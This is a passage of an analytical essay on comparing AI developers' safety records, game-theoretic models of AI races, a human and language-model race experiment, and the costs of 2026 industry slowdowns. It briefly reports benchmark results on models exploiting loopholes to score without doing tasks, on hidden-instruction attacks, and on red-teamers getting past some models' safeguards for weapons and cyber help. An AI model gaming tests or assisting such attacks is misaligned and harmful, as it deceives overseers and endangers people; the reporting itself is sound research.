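| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

Existential safety covers a company's plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, so it is the area closest to sC and sR. Anthropic and OpenAI have the same grade in it, so Anthropic's overall lead comes from other areas, such as governance and openness. These matter too, but a funder who reads the overall score as the chance of safe AI would overestimate the difference between the two companies. The institute's summary gives the best existential safety grade as C−, but its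 table has nothing above D+. Either grade fits Christiano's view that nobody can yet count on controlling superintelligence.

The experts' recommendations help in judging accountability. The experts want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its internal safety advisory group, and they could not tell who at Google DeepMind, apart from its executives, could halt a model's release. They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause, which is relevant to how much these companies would give up for safety.

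The index has serious limits. The experts relied mostly on companies' disclosures, which they could not verify, so they could not always tell a secretive company from a careless one. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, so a company can lose credit for disagreeing about policy. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safeguards. The evidence predates the Hugging Face attack and the pauses that followed.

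Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on what a company says about itself. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes results from 17 benchmarks that the start-up Gray Swan published in December 2026. One test measured how often models exploit loopholes to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, compared with 4.1% for two Anthropic models and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best when attackers hid malicious instructions in the material a model was reading. Those attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time.

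So one Google model had one of the worst results on one test, and a different Google model had the best result on another. Anyone ranking companies has to decide which failure predicts danger in much more capable systems. Exploiting loopholes seems closer to misalignment, while resistance to hidden instructions mainly protects against misuse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a July ranking by the research organisation FAR.AI, also concerned misuse. Its testers tried to make four models assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. They got past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

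Transparency is a poor substitute for either kind of test. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers score how much companies disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 between 2024 and 2025, partly because the researchers changed their criteria. IBM scored 95, well ahead of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but disclosure does not show whether a company could control a superintelligent system.

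These comparisons give some reason to expect better precautions from Anthropic and OpenAI than from xAI. They give much less reason to prefer one of the two leaders to the other on safety, and they give very little evidence about what any company would do after building transformative AI first.

### Checks against favouring one's own side

People tend to be overconfident about which side is the good one, so anyone with a favourite should decide in advance what evidence would change their ranking. Naam, for example, would reconsider his preference for many competing AIs if he believed that a model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. A funder who supports C for its safety work might decide to lower sC if outside testers found a serious problem that C's staff had missed, or if C released a system that its own safety team wanted to hold back. It is best to write these conditions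 down before the next incident, because afterwards it will be easy to find excuses for keeping the same ranking.

A funder can also calculate how good R's future would have to be to reverse the ranking. With vC at 1, the ranking reverses when vR exceeds sC ÷ sR. In the earlier example this threshold is 1.33, so C remains the better winner even if people somewhat prefer R's future. If alignment is easy, the threshold is only 1.02, and the ranking rests almost entirely on a judgement about values, which people in another country or political party may reasonably reject. The funder could ask someone who prefers R to fill in the numbers, and see whether the action still looks worthwhile.

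Another test is to swap the developers' names. Supporters of one developer may see caution when it delays a model, but suspect technical trouble or a publicity stunt when a rival does the same. They should demand the same proof from their favourite as they would from the rival. People whose salary or shares depend on a developer have a particular reason to let somebody else apply this test.

Rankings also change, so they should be cited with a date. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A grant or a career can outlast several changes like these, so supporters should look for ways to withdraw if the developer they favour stops deserving their help.

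## Estimating how help for one developer changes everyone's precautions

Even if C would clearly be the better winner, helping C is only worthwhile if it doesn't lower everyone's precautions too much. We have little direct evidence about how AI companies respond when a rival gets help. Most of the evidence comes from mathematical models of races and from experiments with small stakes, which suggest that the response depends heavily on whether the help goes to the leader, a follower or a newcomer.

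### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between n teams as follows:

1. Each team has a capability c. The model draws it at random between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses its precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (total safety).
3. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.
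4. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds.

The number e measures the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 they don't care who wins, and at e = 1 each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. An e of 0.3 corresponds to the vR of 0.7 in the earlier sum, except that e describes what the developers want and vR describes what is good for the world.

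Capability and precautions share a scale because a team's score is its capability minus its precautions. A capability lead of 0.25 therefore helps a team as much as giving up a quarter of full precautions. If full precautions took a year, that would be roughly a three-month lead. A team gains little by cutting corners when µ is large, because differences in capability usually decide the race. When µ is close to 0, the most reckless team usually wins, so the teams end up taking no precautions.

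Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. This equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

**No information.** Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This is less strange than it sounds, since a company can know how many researchers it has without knowing how hard the problem is. All the teams choose the same s, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one of them lowers s by a tiny amount ε, two things change:

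- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting an equally careful rival win, so it gains ε × s × e/µ.
- If it was going to win anyway, its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n.

Teams cut precautions until the gain from cutting further equals the loss, so each chooses s = µ/(en), capped at 1. With µ = e = 1, each team chooses 1/2 when there are two teams and 1/3 when there are three.

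**Private information.** If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. More capable teams take more precautions because they will probably win anyway. With two teams and e = 1, a team with capability 0.8 chooses s = 0.4 and a team with capability 0.2 chooses s = 0.1.

If every team's capability is public, the leader's precautions depend on the capability gap Δ between the top two teams. To overtake a leader with precautions s, the runner-up has to cut its own to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about s − Δ, the probability that its AI is safe. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e). The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e. If the leader took more precautions than this, the runner-up would do better by overtaking it, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or 1 if the gap is larger than e.

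Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the probability of disaster:

- No information: 1 − µ/(en), or 0 if µ is at least en.
- Private information: 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if µ is below en − e + 1, and otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ).
- Public information: 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) if µ is at least e.

With µ = 1, the formulas give these probabilities:

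| Teams and enmity | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 2, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| n = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| n = 3, e = 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| n = 3, e = 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer. The teams are safest when they have no information. Public information is never more dangerous than private information in the table, but it can be with other numbers. With two teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, the probability of disaster is 42% with public information and 33% with private. This is because even a very strong team takes risks if it can see that another team is close behind. When capabilities are private, the winner takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too.

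### Help for a leader, a follower or a newcomer

Today's developers can learn a good deal about each other from benchmarks and product launches, so the public-information case seems closest to their situation, at least for models already released. In this case, the effect of help depends on the recipient's position. With e = 1, helping the leader widen the gap from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.5. Helping the runner-up narrow the gap from 0.5 to 0.2 lowers the leader's safety by the same amount.

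In this version of the model, the most capable team always wins, so helping a follower that stays behind has a race effect but no winner effect. Suppose R has a capability of 0.7, C has 0.5, and e is 1. R's safety is then 0.2. A grant that lifts C to 0.6 lowers R's safety to 0.1, and a grant that lifts C to 0.7 produces a tie with no precautions. C has to reach 0.9 before the winner is as safe as R was without the grant. Modest support for a careful follower could therefore be worse than no support or a great deal.

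A newcomer that ranks between the best two teams immediately narrows the leader's lead, while one that ranks behind both doesn't change the leader's precautions. If we don't know how capable the newcomer will be, we should expect it to add risk. With µ = 1, for example, adding a third team shrinks the average gap between the best two from 1/3 to 1/4.

Adding teams usually raises the probability of disaster, but it can lower it when capabilities are private and µ is high. With e = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the probability from 56% to 72% if µ is 1, but lowers it from 3% to about 1.3% if µ is 5. When µ is high, only weak teams take risks, and a larger group of teams is less likely to be all weak.

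The effect of help also depends on whether rivals know about it. If they don't know about a grant, they have no reason to react to it, and the recipient can take more precautions because it is more likely to win. With two teams and e = 1, secretly raising a team's capability from 0.4 to 0.6 raises its safety from 0.2 to 0.3. Large investments in AI companies rarely stay secret, but a funder can often choose between paying for something rivals will notice, such as a product launch, and something they probably won't.

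Help can also make rivals more hostile. If it widens the leader's gap from 0.2 to 0.3 but raises enmity, e, from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety falls from 0.4 to 0.3. Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing enmity directly, for example by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims. They also favoured encouraging teams to merge, which reduces both enmity and the number of teams, n.

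### What a careful developer can do in this model

All teams in the model have the same preferences, so C and R would take the same precautions if they had the same lead. The model therefore leaves out the main reason for preferring C.

We can partly fix this by giving each team its own level of enmity. The leader's precautions are limited by the runner-up's temptation to overtake, so the e in Δ/e should be the runner-up's. If C leads by 0.2 and R would hate to lose (e = 1), C's precautions are limited to 0.2, even if C would be happy for R to win safely. If C exceeds this limit, R may overtake it and build a more dangerous system. This suggests that a careful leader's good intentions may do less for safety than a longer lead or a less hostile rival.

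In the model, each team also chooses its precautions once and cannot respond to what the others do. Real developers can change their minds when they see danger, as OpenAI did when it slowed down in August 2026. They can also reward restraint or retaliate, which models of repeated choices to race or pause include. Every precaution in the model slows a team down, although some safety work also makes products more reliable and easier to sell.

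### Luck, waiting and shared resources

In reality, a slightly better team does not always win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model for a race between two states. The chance that state i wins is now

exp(m × kᵢ) / (exp(m × kᵢ) + exp(m × kⱼ))

where k is a state's score and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.2 in score, a state wins about 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the public-information case becomes the same as in the older model.

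Races with a higher m, where luck matters less, are usually more dangerous because cutting corners is more likely to change who wins. Luck therefore weakens the effect of help on both who wins and how careful developers are. If two states are tied and neither changes its precautions, raising one state's capability by 0.1 raises its chance of winning by about 2.5 percentage points when m is 1 and by 38 when m is 20. If a grant could decide the race, rivals are also likely to have a strong reason to react to it.

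Luck also changes the result about information. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. Below that, public information mainly leads states that are far apart to discover this and compete less.

The missile race of the 1950s has been used to illustrate the danger of not knowing a rival's progress. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his missile factories, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States rapidly built up its own missiles. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. But accurate information also made the United States hurry, when the public launch of the Sputnik satellite showed that the Soviet Union really was slightly ahead. Historical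 cases chosen to fit a model are weak evidence for it, but the missile case suggests that someone who exaggerates a rival's progress to raise money could speed up the race without helping anybody win.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also model the case where both states' precautions affect the risk equally, instead of only the winner's. Each state then bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. With no information, µ = e = 1 and no luck, the formula gives precautions of 1/4 instead of 1/2, so the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 75%.

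*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can wait and learn before using a risky technology. In each period, a state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or hold off. Its knowledge grows by chance over time, and with enough knowledge it can use the technology without any risk of disaster. A follower may therefore catch up, and a state may act early partly to stop a reckless rival from acting first.

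In this model, if enmity is moderate or the follower is too weak to have much chance, the follower waits, and the race becomes more dangerous if the follower catches up. This is the usual worry about close races. But if enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, it gambles on an unsafe version while it is behind. Catching up makes it more cautious, so the total risk falls. Helping a desperate follower could then make everyone safer, the opposite of what Armstrong's formula predicts.

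The same model also gives a reason to be careful about funding safety research that every developer can use. In one example with e = 0.3, both states use the most powerful version immediately if its risk of disaster is below about 17%. Between about 17% and 20%, the follower can wait, and above 20% the leader can too. A discovery that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would stop waiting. A much larger reduction would still help. Karnofsky hoped that rivals would copy cheap safety measures from a careful leader, but this example suggests that the benefit depends on whether rivals keep their other precautions after adopting those measures.

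The effect of helping a developer can also depend on where its money and staff come from. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, when more companies share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and the risk of disaster rises. This result applies better to a newcomer that hires its researchers from existing developers than to one that brings in new people and money.

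New money always makes the technology arrive sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the chance that its arrival ends in disaster depends on the number of companies. The effect changes direction at a critical number, above which companies race even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that entry by a cautious public developer can sometimes improve matters.

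### An experiment with people

These models assume that everyone calculates correctly. To see what people actually do, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran the online game reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired strangers and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. A round paid each player 1 unit if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe player got 0.6.

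The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had acted unsafely, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

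The temptation to make an unsafe move was strong even in the riskiest group. Over nine rounds, two players who always played safe would tie and earn 59 units each. If one player made a single unsafe move, that player would win the race with only a 10% chance of a setback, and could expect to earn about 99 units.

The researchers recruited 471 people. After losing those who failed a test of the rules, ran out of time or dropped out for other reasons, they had 338 people from 172 pairs in their main analysis, with 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. They had registered two predictions before collecting the data:

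- People would choose the safe option more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. In fact they chose the unsafe option about 56% of the time in both groups.
- People's willingness to gamble, which they showed in a separate task before the race, would predict their unsafe choices. It did not.

The team added the 10% group after seeing that people behaved differently from what its original model predicted. This group chose the unsafe option 64% of the time. A simple evolutionary model of the same game, in which strategies that earn more become more common, predicts a much sharper change, with unsafe choices falling from 99% at the lowest risk and 98% at the middle level to 2% at the highest. The model fits the data better if it includes a lot of random behaviour. This mismatch is a reason not to take the exact percentages from any race model literally.

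In an exploratory analysis designed after their predictions had failed, the researchers found that people were more likely to be unsafe after their opponent had been. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high in the round after an opponent's unsafe move. At those odds, someone who would otherwise be unsafe half the time would be unsafe about 70% of the time. The pattern held in every version the researchers reported in their main analysis, but it was only borderline in the statistical model they had registered in advance.

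The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, the one who was behind was more likely to be unsafe next, but this effect was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis controlled for each person's first move. In the simpler analysis, people who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to be unsafe. One difficulty is that unsafe moves put people ahead, so the effect of a player's position is hard to separate from the habits that produced it.

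The first pattern matters more to a funder because if one developer visibly cuts precautions after receiving help, its rival may follow, which would make the total effect larger than the first developer's response. But the researchers warn that their results are associations and do not show that one player's move caused the other's. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more careful people would have been without a race.

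### The same game with language models

It would be convenient if AI systems could stand in for people, because they could play thousands of such races cheaply. In a follow-up with Fernández Domingos and Han among the authors, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, they chose the unsafe option this often:

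| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but it responded very differently. The opponent's last move was by far the best predictor of a person's next move, but it contributed very little to predicting GPT-5.4-nano's. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, which no human group came close to doing.

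The models differed widely from one another, but most of them varied less from race to race than people varied from one another. Small changes in the instructions could also greatly change how a model played. Telling a model that its company's chief was a risk-taker, rather than very cautious, raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, willingness to gamble had made almost no difference to how often they chose the unsafe option.

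Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players. But adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, so these results are weak evidence about how a new competitor affects safety.

Such models also may not understand the game. When the researchers separately tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. They didn't run this test on the seven models in the table, and more capable models may do better. But a plausible sequence of moves doesn't show that a model has weighed the risks, and these results give no reason to treat its choices as a forecast of what its developer would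 do.

### From games to companies

The human experiment is somewhat more relevant to companies, because people run them. It suggests that people can match a rival's recklessness even when only a few pounds are at stake. But a setback in the game harmed only the winner, whereas misaligned AI could harm everyone. Real executives also know a lot about their rivals and can talk to them. They may be more careful than anonymous players because the stakes are higher, or less careful because there is more to win.

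We can therefore use the models to find how strong a response would have to be to change a decision, without assuming that companies will respond as strongly as the teams in the model. Suppose R leads C by three months, full precautions would take a year, and R and C each regard the other's safe win as 70% as good as their own. Then the gap is 0.25 and e is 0.3, so Armstrong's formula puts R's safety at 0.83. Help that brings C one month closer lowers R's safety to 0.56, while help that puts R one month further ahead raises it to 1.

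In the earlier example, a fall of 4.5 points in both developers' safety chances cancelled the benefit of raising C's chance of winning by 10 points. That fall is about a sixth of the one the formula gives. If luck matters enough that one month of help gives C those 10 points, the help is worthwhile only if real developers respond less than about a sixth as strongly as the teams in the model. Karnofsky's view that most developers would race anyway implies a weak response. Someone who thinks the leading companies watch each other closely and adjust their testing to match could easily estimate a response above a sixth.

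The conversion from months to precautions is only a guess. A funder could improve it with records of how long each company tested its models before release, how much of its computing power went to safety work, and whether either figure fell after a rival raised money or released a better model.

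## Estimating what is lost by slowing down

When C slows down alone, R becomes more likely to win even if no one helps it. In the earlier example, a lone slowdown that added 5 points to C's safety did net harm if it lowered C's chance of being first by more than about 4.7 points. For smaller slowdowns, each point of safety is worth about one point of C's chance of winning. A developer considering a delay therefore has to estimate how much the delay would lower its chance of being first. A government considering slowing down all its companies has to make the same estimate for the country.

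### What a careful developer gives up

The loss depends on how close the next developer is. If a company leads its nearest American rival by three months and Chinese developers by seven, a six-week delay uses up almost half of its lead over that rival but only a fifth of its lead over the Chinese developers. So the same delay is much riskier for a company acting alone than for a country whose companies all slow down together.

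A developer that slows down can lose revenue quickly. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports, based on the IPO prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, that more than 80% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. This figure exaggerates how much revenue Anthropic would lose from a six-month gap between models, because many customers would keep using an older Claude if there were nothing newer. How many left would depend on what rivals were selling. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 145% to 45% in the third quarter of 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* links this partly to a period when customers disliked several of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's were impressive, although seasonal demand may also have contributed.

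Anthropic has also promised to pay at least 417 billion dollars to rent chips and servers, whatever happens to its business. It had about 131 billion dollars in cash and short-term investments in June, so it can easily afford a delay of a few weeks. During a pause of a year or more, it would have to find another use for the chips or keep paying for them while they sat mostly unused.

Slowing down could make it harder or easier to recruit and keep staff. Researchers who want to work on the most capable models may leave, but restraint attracts others. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became much more interested in the practice after a few recruits told them it was the reason. Haste can also drive people away. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, his former employer, of gambling with people's lives.

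A company that falls behind may also have less say over the industry's standards. Amodei thinks a leader can do more to pull others towards better practices, though he concedes in a footnote that a company in second place can still do so to some extent. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. If C loses the lead, it therefore loses some of its influence on R's precautions, but R also has less reason to hurry.

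### The companies' own slowdowns in 2026

Several companies slowed down in 2026, so we have some evidence about what restraint costs, although most of it comes from the companies themselves.

Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June, the longest of these delays. In a post on X in October, Amodei estimated that this gave up a significant part of a lead of several months. Outsiders can check some of the dates. Tech Trenches recounts that Anthropic announced the model in April, calling it too dangerous for the public, and that an unauthorised group got access to it the same day. But nobody outside the company can check how close Mythos was to being ready in February. Holding back a release also doesn't stop a company from using the model in its own research, so Anthropic may have lost more of its lead in products than in developing AI.

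OpenAI slowed down in August after the attack on Hugging Face, which gave it an obvious safety reason to pause. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026), the technology columnist M.G. Siegler lists some less flattering explanations: OpenAI and Anthropic might want to keep competitors out or limit their spending before selling shares, or they might have run out of computing power. Outsiders could not see how much training OpenAI would have done had it not slowed down.

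In September, OpenAI paused training again and shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Only OpenAI knows how much the model would have earned and whether safety was the only reason for shelving it. The gap in its products was short, since Gray Swan's December benchmarks already include GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic also temporarily changed its pace over the summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these changes were a good first step, but he asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry instead of case-by-case decisions.

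The best-documented slowdown is Anthropic's delay of its next model's pretraining from November to January. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Anthropic warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. The prospectus is better evidence than an essay because a company risks legal trouble if it misleads investors, though outsiders still can't check the dates.

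Anthropic has given up staff time on capabilities as well as delaying its work. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to work such as security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following them. Anthropic employs about 5,300 people. It will recover some of the lost time by continuing smaller experiments during the delay. Amodei says he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the progress by January.

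The rise in Anthropic's share price is weak evidence that investors were not alarmed by the delay. The shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of Amodei's announcement, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. But Tech Trenches points out that a major share index added Anthropic that day, which forced some funds to buy.

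Rivals kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. These releases show that Google hadn't joined the slowdown, but they came before Amodei's announcement, so they can't be a response to it. Anthropic also kept selling new products, including Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* ranks that model first on one widely used index later that month.

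The delay could not have cost Anthropic its place on that index yet, because the delayed model would not have been ready in November anyway. No pause in training lasted long enough to show whether customers and staff would stay through a year of restraint, or whether a rival could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed down during the summer, so neither fell as far behind the other as it might have if it had slowed down alone.

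Anthropic seems to expect to lose a lot from a longer slowdown. As TheZvi reads its prospectus, the company won't slow its research unilaterally, and it expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to do AI research. Prospectuses tend to list every conceivable risk, but this passage describes the company's central plan.

### Why followers may slow down too

If all American companies slowed down, the nearest followers would be Chinese. David Sacks, President Trump's former chief adviser on AI, argued that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so every month counted. Amodei similarly wrote in his September essay that democracies can slow down by no more than the length of their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead.

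Both arguments treat the followers' speed as fixed. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, argued in December 2026 that it depends on the leader's speed, because Chinese companies are "drafting", like a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. If the leader slows down, a follower that relies on drafting slows down too.

The most discussed form of drafting is distillation, which Toner (2026) defined in testimony to the US Senate as prompting one model to produce outputs that a developer then uses to train another. She cited an Anthropic report that three Chinese companies had used over 24,000 accounts to do this. By September, Anthropic had found that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* in the Hindustan Times.

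Distillation saves so much because American companies now use over half of their computing power on reinforcement learning and related methods, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from the ones that work. A follower can copy the successful solutions without running the failed attempts. For example, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. The technique worked well on this small model, but matching the best American systems this way is a much bigger task.

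Followers can learn from a leader without copying any outputs. ChinaTalk gives the example of two identical companies, one of which waits a few months and buys the same training data for a tenth of the price. That company can come out ahead by spending the savings on something else. Followers can also learn from stolen secrets, published techniques and gossip. Knowing that something is possible can be enough to make others try it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

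A chip shortage also makes it harder for Chinese companies to take advantage of an American slowdown. Tom's Hardware describes reports that Zhipu AI, the developer of the GLM models, postponed releases after losing access to rented chips. DeepSeek is trying to switch to Chinese chips, which would make restrictions on chip access less effective.

Followers might slow down because they too fear a disaster. After Amodei's essay in September, Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, and in November OpenAI said it would rather give up superintelligence than lose control of it. OpenAI named no limit or date, so this is weak evidence of what it would do if Anthropic stopped. There is less reason to expect caution from Chinese companies, which ChinaTalk says tend to rush their models out. In the model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a follower waits only if it isn't desperate to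 win or has little chance of winning.

### ChinaTalk's estimate for a US slowdown

ChinaTalk combined research by Epoch AI with an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington:

1. Chinese models are about seven months behind the best American ones.
2. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones. Going by how AI has improved with computing power in the past, this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months.
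3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months for the Chinese companies.

Subtracting 6.5 from 13 leaves a lead of 6.5 months, close to the seven that Epoch measured. ChinaTalk's author suspects that drafting is worth more than 6.5 months, since distillation is only part of it. The author also adds two months to the American lead because American companies often hold back their best models for months before release. That would make the real lead about nine months.

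The figure of seven months agrees with Epoch's own data, which give an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. Other estimates differ, partly because they compare different models:

- NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported in July that the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.
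- 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives a gap of six and a half months.
- In November, Tom's Hardware reported that the gap could grow to nine months as chips became scarcer and distillation harder.

The lead also varies by task. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, briefly took first place on a popular coding leaderboard in July.

The figures of 13 and 6.5 months are much less certain. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress based its estimate of distillation on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments. Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington, similarly concluded that the gap could almost double without distillation. But we can observe only the difference between the two figures. If computing power gave a lead of ten months and drafting recovered three, we would see the same seven-month gap, but Chinese companies would depend much less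 on American progress.

### Limiting development or delaying release

ChinaTalk separates two ways of slowing down. A government could limit what companies use to develop AI, such as computing power or automated research, or it could make them wait longer before releasing finished models.

Limits on computing power reduce the lead less than people might expect, because each step forward in AI takes several times as much computing power as the last. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. The table shows what the lead would be at this rate if American companies could use only part of their computing power to improve AI. These figures are an original calculation, based on the assumption that the past relationship continues to hold.

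| Computing power American companies can use | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting recovers half | Lead if drafting recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| A quarter | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | 0 months |

The column in which drafting recovers half is probably more accurate than the last one, since there is less to copy from a leader that is only slightly ahead. In that column, American companies would lose about a quarter of their lead if they gave up half of their computing power. These are the eventual leads, and the gap might take months to shrink that far.

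Limits on automated research are harder to assess. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. About 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. If so, banning that use completely would cut its pace from 2 to about 1.2 times the earlier speed, a fall of 40%. A Chinese company with no such ban might then catch up quickly, if its own models were good enough to speed up its research.

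Anthropic has adopted a much smaller limit of this kind. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research into more capable ones, although safety research can continue. The rule delays that use of each model by at most two weeks, but Anthropic decides what counts as safety research, and Tech Trenches notes that nobody has promised to check whether it complies.

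Delaying release works differently. Suppose Chinese models are seven months behind and American companies, which had been releasing their models immediately, start holding them for six months:

- If Chinese companies depend entirely on released models, they stay seven months behind what is on sale. That puts them 13 months behind the models American companies are using internally.
- If they don't depend on American models at all, they stay seven months behind the internal models and are only one month behind what is on sale.

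In both cases, the United States keeps its lead in developing AI. American companies could lose revenue, especially if Chinese models are only a month behind theirs, although ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese companies.

Such a delay can also make followers seem to catch up when they haven't. The UK institute compared Chinese models with already public American ones. Anthropic was holding Mythos back for part of the period before the institute's study, so some of the narrowing of the gap may reflect later American releases rather than faster Chinese progress.

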